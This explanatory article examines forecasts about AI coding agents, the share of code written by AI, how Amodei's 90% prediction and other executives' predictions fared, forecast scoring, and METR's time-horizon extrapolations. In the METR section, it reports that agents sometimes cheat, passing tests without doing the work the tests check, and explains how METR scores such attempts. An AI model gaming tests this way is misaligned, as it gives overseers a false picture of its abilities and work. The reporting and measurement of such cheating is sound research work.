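# Forecasts about AI coding agents, human employment and human survival

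## What do these forecasts predict, and how is a forecast judged?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps to complete a software task, with little human input. Programmers adopted these agents quickly in 2025 and 2026. In a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used one at work at least weekly, according to t3n's *KI verdrängt den Nachwuchs* (2026). Some public predictions about what comes next concern only how programmers will work, others concern employment in general, and a few concern whether humanity will still exist in the 2030s. Company heads, researchers, economists and amateur forecasters base their forecasts on different kinds of evidence, and news reports often group the predictions under one headline.

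### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces more text. The model by itself cannot open a file or run a program. *How coding agents work* (Willison) describes the agent as software that acts as a harness for the model and gives it tools to call in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a command to run or a final answer to the user. If it returns a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of commands until the model returns a final answer.

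UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, use the example of an ordinary bug that crashes a program when someone searches for nothing. The developer tells the agent that empty searches should print "no results" and that other searches must keep working. The agent searches the project for the code that handles empty queries, runs the relevant tests, edits a few lines, runs the tests again and shows the developer which lines changed. In the slides, the human still chooses the task and accepts or rejects the result. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into similar stages: understanding the report, gathering context, locating the fault, writing the patch and validating it. Locating the fault can be a large part of the job. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests.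 On average, the report was 195 words long, the code ran to 438,000 lines and the human developers' own fix was about 33 lines. A fix counted as successful if the tests that failed before it now passed and the tests that passed before it still passed.

### Six claims that headlines run together

1. AI writes most code.
2. AI completes long tasks alone.
3. Each developer produces more.
4. Companies employ fewer developers.
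5. Fewer people have jobs of any kind.
6. Humanity does not survive.

Any item on the list can be true even if the next one is false.

The share of code written by AI is the percentage of new code that a model produced. It depends heavily on whose code is counted, and also on the unit (lines, commits or merged changes) and whether code that AI merely "assisted" is included. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Anthropic's agent Claude Code, gave a figure of 100% for his own work, while a spokesperson gave 70% to 90% for the company. A study in *Science* the same month estimated about 29% for Python functions written in the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's figure for April 2026 and notes that the code was subject to engineers' approval. The share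 doesn't measure how long AI can work alone. A developer who asks a model for one function at a time, and reads each before asking for the next, could reach 100% even if the AI never worked alone for more than a minute.

Another measure, the time horizon, shows whether AI can complete long tasks alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, regardless of how long the model itself runs. The far end of this scale is what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls an automated coder, a system that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company without human programmers.

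If an agent finishes a day's work by itself but the developer then needs a day to find out whether to trust it, the developer has gained nothing, even though the AI completed a long task alone. A survey of 1,000 developers by the software company Adaptavist suggests something similar. According to ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, nearly seven in ten said that overseeing agents was now an explicit part of their daily role, and developers reported spending more time than ever on reviewing code. These self-reports don't measure output. Direct counts of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much merged code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the true gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly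 Building Its Own AI Successor*.

If developers do produce more, the number companies want will depend on how much more software customers buy. If each developer's output doubled while demand tripled, companies would need 50% more developers. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made a similar argument in March 2025. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quotes him as saying that the most productive company gains market share and can then offer more products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since reported 30% more code submissions and a third fewer reversals in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, the company's new AI system. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that these figures do not establish how much of the change AI caused. The figures also don't include the number of engineers.

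A trade can shrink without total employment falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 7% fewer "computer programmers" in 2035 than in 2025, partly because of automation. It uses the term narrowly, for people who write code to someone else's specification. The bureau expects the broader group of software developers, who design systems, to keep growing, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*. Since job losses in one software occupation can coincide with growth in a closely related one, they are weak evidence about jobs in other fields, such as nursing or electrical work.

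Finally, mass unemployment and human extinction are separate outcomes, and either could happen without the other. People could still live, well or badly, in a country where machines do nearly all the paid work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI eventually to do everything humans can, and in the interview that Fore reports he went on to discuss how people should then think about "usefulness and uselessness". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Either could happen during full employment.

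Forecasters who connect code with survival usually rely on two more ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though definitions differ enough that a predicted date for AGI means little without one. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. This term is also loosely defined. In October 2026 Pichai said that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. His colleague Sergey Brin said the company was starting the process, and most researchers interviewed for a report by Gladstone AI expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* presents these statements as optimism and caution. They may not conflict, since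 a company can start the process while still far from its end state.

### When a prediction can be checked

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early in his research that expert forecasters are often extremely vague and rarely answer for their mistakes. According to the economist Tim Harford, Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait to see whether it was right. Forecasting tournaments add a resolution rule, which states in advance who will decide whether the event happened and what data they will use.

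In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. The prediction had a deadline and a number but no rule for whose code counted, so Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had to choose an interpretation before it could dispute the result. The government's projection for computer programmers is much easier to judge because the occupation has a definition, the final year is 2035, and a statistical agency does the counting.

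Many estimates of p(doom) fail on all three counts. The term is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Axios points out that some people who give a number mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control, so two people who both say 10% may be predicting different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more exact forecast in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But if that happened, nobody would be left to record it. Tetlock is now involved in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths. Harford thinks we might learn something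 about the larger risks from these smaller disasters, since people can observe them.

### How to score a probability

A single outcome almost never shows that a probability was wrong. When a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, the day should still stay dry three times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore requires looking at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Good forecasts need calibration, but calibration isn't enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

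The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is (*f* − *o*)², averaged over all the questions, where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If one person gives an event 90%, another gives it 60%, and it does not happen, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. Had it happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. The bolder forecaster therefore does 0.15 better than the other if the event happens and 0.45 worse if it does not.

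Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25. If the error were not squared, the honest answer would score 0.42 on average and a claim of total certainty 0.30, so forecasters would do best by exaggerating. The paper reports a score of 0.086 for superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, and 0.103 for the best AI systems then on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting. A person would score 0.086 by saying 71% for everything that happened and 29% for everything that did not.

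The score is poor at comparing forecasts of rare events. If one person gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and none occurs, they score 0.01 and 0.000001. Their probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, but the difference in their scores is so small that the result of almost any other question would outweigh it.

### Conditions and averages

A conditional forecast applies only if something else holds. "If nobody slows AI development, there is a 40% chance of mass unemployment by 2035" (an invented example) is neither right nor wrong if governments do slow it. Someone who thinks the condition has a 50% chance of holding would put the overall chance of mass unemployment at 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, plus the chance that development slows and mass unemployment happens anyway. Reporting the 40% without the condition changes the forecast. Conditions are also easy to miss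 in ordinary speech. Amodei said that developers would become more productive as long as some small pieces of the work still needed a human, then immediately added that AI would eventually take those pieces too. He sounds optimistic about programming if a quotation leaves out the second claim, and pessimistic if it includes it.

Groups bring another trap. Imagine a hundred people, ninety of whom give extinction a 1% chance and ten of whom give it 50%. The median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 1%. The mean is 5.9%. Both are correct, and a headline writer may pick either. Real estimates behave in the same way. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Amodei at 10% to 25% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. It also quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who gives no figure but thinks doom much less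 likely than a nuclear holocaust. Taking midpoints and counting LeCun as zero, the median is 17.5% and the mean about 30%. Drop Yampolskiy and the mean falls to 13%, while the median hardly moves. (Five hand-picked people who do not share a definition of doom are no sample of anything, so none of these averages deserves quoting as an estimate.)

### Who makes the forecasts

Harford observes that people forecast for many reasons besides wanting to be right, such as attention and reputation. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods did not work especially well and who heavily advertised his more successful calls. Every kind of forecaster has some incentive other than accuracy, though the incentives differ.

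Company leaders see systems and internal figures that outsiders do not, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it warned in June 2026 that AI might soon improve itself and urged an industry-wide pause. Warning that a product may be dangerously capable also advertises it, but it invites regulation too, so we can't judge from the commercial motive alone whether the warning is sincere, let alone correct.

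AI researchers know how the systems work, but that doesn't mean they know how labour markets work or how to put numbers on unprecedented events. Hinton has said that anybody who makes estimates like his own is "really just making a wild guess". Many researchers work for the companies whose products they assess. Selection also matters, because people who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety and probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about extinction.

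Economists have long records of how earlier technologies affected employment. But their data arrive late, and their methods rely on precedent, so they would work poorly if AI turns out to have none. Some economists also work for companies with a stake in the answer. For example, Indeed and Glassdoor, which make money from job advertisements, concluded in a joint report that AI had so far done little to cause large-scale job losses, according to International Business Times.

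Superforecasters are the only group chosen for accuracy. They emerged from a tournament on geopolitical questions run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, in which a team from the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley trained forecasters and measured their results. The Society of Actuaries (2015) reports that this team outperformed many of the other participants. The superforecasters' record covers short-term questions, where it is usually right to predict that nothing dramatic will happen before the deadline. It is unknown whether this habit works equally well for forecasts about AI in 2050.

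Prediction platforms such as Metaculus gather forecasts from anyone who signs up, publish a rule for resolving each question and combine the answers. Users choose which questions to answer, so a question about AGI attracts people already interested in AGI. Participants in prediction markets stake money, which discourages idle guesses. But nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so the price of that bet is a poor measure of the risk.

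## Which predictions about AI writing code have come due, and were they right?

By November 2026, the deadlines of several well-known predictions about AI and code had passed. Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast is the most quoted. It is also the most useful to examine, because he gave a number and a date and has since returned to the claim several times.

### Amodei's 90 percent

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, when its president asked him what AI would do to jobs. The Council published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Amodei thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to have plenty left to do at that stage, because they would still have to specify what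 the program should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the work in with existing code and judge whether a design was secure.

The 90% forecast came due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the other forecast on 10 March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant. The most natural reading is code in general, since the question was about employment across the economy and he spoke of a "world", not a company. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience.

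Nobody counts all the code in the world, but the figures available in September 2025 were far below 90%. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked the forecast at six months and cited two large companies. Sundar Pichai had given a figure of more than 25% for Google in late 2024. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories was probably "written by software". Nadella's figure covers Microsoft's existing code, some of it many years old, while Google's covers new code. AI's share of existing code can be much lower than its share of new code. If a company with no AI-written code adds 10% to its code in a year, and AI writes all of the new code, AI's share of the total is only about 9%.

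Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of a startup called Julius AI, gave a split estimate to The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025). He wouldn't have been surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he put the share for the backend systems behind it much lower. The reporters also asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. It returned an F, along with an estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. (A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, however pleasing the source.)

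The best independent measurement is the *Science* study by Simone Daniotti and colleagues, which produced the 29% estimate for Python functions written in the United States. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human ones and ran it on tens of millions of changes on GitHub, so their result does not depend on what a company chooses to publish. But it covers only public code in one programming language, and a classifier can easily go wrong when a person has reworked the AI's draft. More importantly, the data stop around the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke. The 29% is therefore the starting point for his forecast, and the share would have had to triple in about nine months for him to be right.

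A more recent figure, from the notes to a podcast episode with Boris Cherny, *Head of Claude Code*, is that Claude Code accounted for 4% of public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in early 2026. The notes don't explain the method. The figure leaves out every rival agent and probably any AI code that people saved under their own names, so it can't serve as an estimate of all AI-written commits.

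On the natural reading, then, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. AI's share of new code at Google has since risen quickly, to about half by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. But even Google, one of the companies best placed to use AI, was still short of 90% seven months after the deadline.

### Did it come true at Anthropic?

Amodei has defended the forecast by pointing to his own company. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought the prediction false because the company didn't fire 90% of its engineers. He never predicted those firings, so their absence doesn't count against the forecast, but a figure of 70% would. He later told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90%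 of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was the case "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, collected these remarks and disagreed with Amodei. A little over seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across Anthropic, meaning lines added to a code base that other employees might use. Only a minority of teams were near 90%. The estimate draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it, and they can't check Amodei's number either.

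Redwood Research called it charitable to read the prediction as applying only to Anthropic. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* was less sure, because AI should write the largest share of code at companies doing routine work with many small variations on familiar patterns, and a smaller share at companies building something new. The commenter conceded that Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product. It is therefore hard to say in advance whether AI should write more of the code at Anthropic than at the average company, or less, though the published figures suggest that it wrote more.

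If we take the forecast to be about Anthropic, it was wrong. Redwood Research assumed that "three to six months" put Amodei's median at about four and a half months, and read this as a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42, which is poor, but it is the score of a single forecast. Redwood Research was more troubled that Amodei had claimed success without clearly correcting the record, and it noted that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast. It also praised him for making a checkable prediction, and worried that criticism would discourage others from doing so.

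Its own guess was that Anthropic would reach 90%, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast. The company's published figures suggest that this was about right or slightly early. Anthropic put the AI share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That was eighteen months after the forecast and a year after the last date Amodei gave.

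Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) deserves more weight than an interview, because investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also didn't explain how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits, and it acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

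Anthropic's spoken figures have tended to be higher than its written ones. In January 2026, according to Fortune, Cherny put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", well above the spokesperson's 70% to 90%. In June, Fortune (2026) described him as saying that Claude Code was writing all of Anthropic's code. The company's written figure for May was "over 80%".

The twelve-month forecast came due in March 2026. Redwood Research observed that people often misquote it. Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by then, so the forecast cannot turn out false. Without the "may", it was wrong for the industry as a whole and, on the spokesperson's figures, probably for Anthropic too. Yet some sceptics had softened by this point. The technology blog Daring Fireball had noted the anniversary in advance, expecting to laugh at the forecast. Its *Claim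 Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei was not exactly right but had mainly been too facile. Amodei himself told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the entire period covered by a forecast of three to six months.

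### Why 90% of the code can mean so little

Whether AI was writing 90% of code in September 2025 depends on which code is counted. The figure was false for all code worldwide and for merged lines at Anthropic, but true for certain Anthropic teams. Few people think of throwaway scripts when they hear "the code", but Redwood Research thought that counting them, along with all other code that was at all useful, would put Anthropic closer to 90% than to 50% even then.

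Cherny has become known for saying that coding is "solved", but in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* he explained that he meant the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple codebases. He said it was not solved for large organisations with old and complicated code, such as NASA, and that the model still made mistakes there. He also described asking a couple of hundred startup founders, in about May 2026, whether Claude Code wrote all of their code. Half raised their hands, and only one person said it wrote none. These were tiny new companies at the forefront of AI use, so the share was presumably lower elsewhere.

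A high share also doesn't require people to write any less. Suppose that engineers keep writing the same amount by hand while AI adds more on top, until the total is *M* times what it was. AI's share is then 1 − 1/*M*. A tenfold increase in code gives 90%, even though nobody has stopped typing. Anthropic's figures for the spring of 2026 fit this formula well: eight times as much merged code per engineer as in 2024 would give 87.5%, and the company reported "over 80%". (Many of its engineers have in fact stopped writing code by hand. The formula shows only that the percentage can't tell us so.)

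The September figures fit less well. By then the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times that of 2024, according to Business Standard. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, each engineer would still be writing more than 4.5 times as much code as they produced in 2024. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Either Claude's share of the volume is well above 90%, or Anthropic measures "contributions" and "volume" in different units, so that one small human edit counts as much as a very large batch of AI code.

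METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, lists reasons why growth in Anthropic's code might overstate growth in real output. AI code may take more than twice as many lines to do the same thing. Engineers may also be producing a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If an engineer writes 100 lines by hand and has an agent add 900 lines of this low-stakes code, AI writes 90% of the code, but the value of the engineer's output grows to between 1.45 and 2.8 times what it was. Redwood Research guessed that output had less than doubled. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure this growth, but experiments on productivity can test it directly.

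### Other predictions by executives

Mark Zuckerberg's forecast had the earliest deadline. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have, during 2025, an AI that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer. (ITPro's version, that Zuckerberg "believes AI will replace engineers", leaves out the date, the "probably" and the level of seniority.) He gave no test for what counts as a mid-level engineer. If it means writing the code a mid-level engineer would write, there is a decent case that he was right. Cherny stopped editing code by hand in about November 2025, and in a post Fortune quoted the following January, he said he had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. But Cherny is a very experienced engineer, and he was choosing and directing the work. Companies expect a mid-level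 engineer to take on a piece of work, find out what is wanted and answer for the result, and nothing Cherny reported shows an AI doing that by the end of 2025.

In a June 2024 talk to employees that later leaked to the press, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said it was possible that most developers would not be coding in 24 months, or after "some amount of time" that he could not exactly predict. His wording was too hedged to be proved wrong, but most people heard it as a forecast for June 2026, and that forecast almost certainly failed. If only half of the founders in Cherny's audience had handed over all of their coding by May, most of the world's developers had not. A Stack Overflow survey of 30,000 programmers also suggests this, since six in ten said that they actively try to avoid AI, according to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero*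 (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the JetBrains finding that 90% of developers use an agent at work every week. Perhaps many use AI because their employers expect them to, or the two surveys reached different people. Neither survey included a question about whether developers had stopped coding.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that we might be six to twelve months away from a model doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. This was a larger claim than his March 2025 forecast, in which he had left tasks such as deciding on the design to humans. The six-month date passed in July 2026 and the twelve-month date is in January 2027, so the forecast is still open. The evidence so far is against it. In Platformer's interview, Cherny said that typing code had taken up perhaps half of his old working day, with the rest spent on users,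 planning and debugging, and that his team was constantly short of good engineers. Engineers were still directing and reviewing Claude's work, according to Anthropic's October filing. The company had 5,300 employees by the end of September, up from 940 at the end of 2024, though it didn't say how many were engineers.

Cherny predicted that "the title software engineer is going to start to go away" by the end of 2026, on a podcast that Fortune (2026) quoted in February. He expected "builder" to replace it and the change to be painful for many people. News outlets have since turned this prediction about a job title into two other claims. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí* reported that the profession would start to change considerably by the end of the year, and Infobae reported that software engineering jobs would start to disappear. Infobae's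 claim about employment doesn't match what Cherny told Platformer, which was that he expected some companies to need fewer engineers and others to need many more. He also predicted "100 times more engineers than there are today", if the word covers everyone who writes code or has agents write it. Estimates of the number of professional developers in the world usually run to 20 or 30 million. A hundred times that would be more than half of the world's workers, so "engineer" in this prediction must mean something close to "person who uses a computer at work".

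CNN went back to Cherny in November 2026. The occupation still existed, although its tasks had changed, and he said he couldn't predict how long the transition would take. He now thought the title might become "builder" or might stay "software engineer" but cover a much broader job. The forecast has until 31 December, but the deadline hardly matters, because a single company changing the title would be enough for it to "start to go away".

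### Earlier predictions of the end of programming

Cherny likes to compare AI with the tractor, which by his account took about 70 years to outnumber the horse on American farms, though he expects AI to move much faster. Programming has closer precedents. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote a machine's numbered instructions one by one. "Automatic programming" meant software that would produce those instructions from something closer to ordinary mathematics. IBM's 1954 preliminary report on one such system, FORTRAN, claimed that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

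This was largely right, given what "coding" meant then. Compilers, the programs that do this translation, have produced nearly all machine instructions for decades, so by that measure software was writing well over 90% of the code long before Claude existed. But people began to use "coding" for the work that remained, which was writing FORTRAN, and they still had to debug it. Cheaper programming also made many more programs worth writing. The United States had a few thousand programmers at most when IBM published its report, and the 1970 census counted well over 100,000.

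The next wave came around 1981, when the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. Martin argued that computers were multiplying much faster than people who could program them, so office workers would have to build their own applications with simple query languages and report generators. Many did, above all with spreadsheets. But the number of professional programmers also grew, from about 443,000 in 1983 to 699,000 in 2000 according to US labour statistics, while the number of systems analysts and computer scientists rose from 276,000 to about 1.8 million.

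Both episodes support Cherny's view that more people will make software, but they are weaker evidence about how many of those people will be professionals. A compiler could not choose what to build or find its own mistakes, so every gain in speed still left work that only a programmer could do. Amodei expects AI to take over those remaining tasks. If he is right, the growth in programmer numbers after 1954 and 1981 is a poor guide to how those numbers will change next.

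| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code (everyone's) | September 2025 | False |
| The same, for Anthropic's code only | September 2025 | False at the deadline; the company reports passing 90% by September 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen across the industry; "may" means it cannot strictly fail |
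| Zuckerberg, January 2025: an AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Arguable for writing code; not shown for the rest of the job |
| Garman, June 2024: possible that most developers no longer code | About June 2026 | Almost certainly did not happen; heavily hedged |
| Amodei, January 2026: a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open; not met so far |
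| Cherny, February 2026: the title "software engineer" starts to go away | End of 2026 | Open; the title survives, and "starts to" is too vague to test |
| IBM, 1954: FORTRAN virtually eliminates coding and debugging | None | Largely right about machine instructions, wrong about debugging; programmer numbers soared |
| Martin, about 1981: applications without programmers | None | Partly right about office workers; programmer numbers rose |

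## What is expected of coding agents by 2030, and how are the dates worked out?

Many forecasts of what coding agents will do by 2030 start from a METR chart that plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when a model should manage a week's or a month's work. The calculation is simple, but people disagree about the measurements that go into it and about how closely METR's test tasks resemble real work.

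### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. A few tasks take eight hours or more.

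METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. (If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.) METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

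Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives ½, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). In the 2025 results, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. A β of about 0.86 gives a factor of five.

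METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. That rate is an average across tasks. Of those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed request may therefore not help a developer.

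### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it will be

H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, or nearly 14 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times. METR means a month of connected work here. It wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

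The date then depends on the doubling time, *d*. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, and so expected AI to manage month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and found doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Counting from Opus 4.6, AI would reach a month-long horizon in about 11 months (January 2027) if the doubling time is 89 days, 16 months (June 2027) if it is 131 days, and 26 months (April 2028) if it is 207 days. These dates differ mostly because the doubling times are measured from different starting years.

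Forecasters also adjust the result by judgement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes her forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. In January the best measured horizon was about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The next month, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. By early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative.

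### How exact are the starting point and the slope?

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. The table gives the number of months from February 2026 to a month-long horizon for the central estimate and both ends of the confidence interval.

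| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 131 days | 21 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 207 days | 34 months | 26 months | 9 months |

The dates run from June 2026 to December 2028. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

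Cheating is another source of uncertainty, because agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work it is supposed to check. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. For example, a model that attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three would have a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if METR discards those attempts. The same results can therefore fall above or below the 50% line. In June 2026, METR gave three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

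The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

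An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR's stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) compares 26 AI models on 228 tasks and finds that equal steps on the time-horizon chart differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

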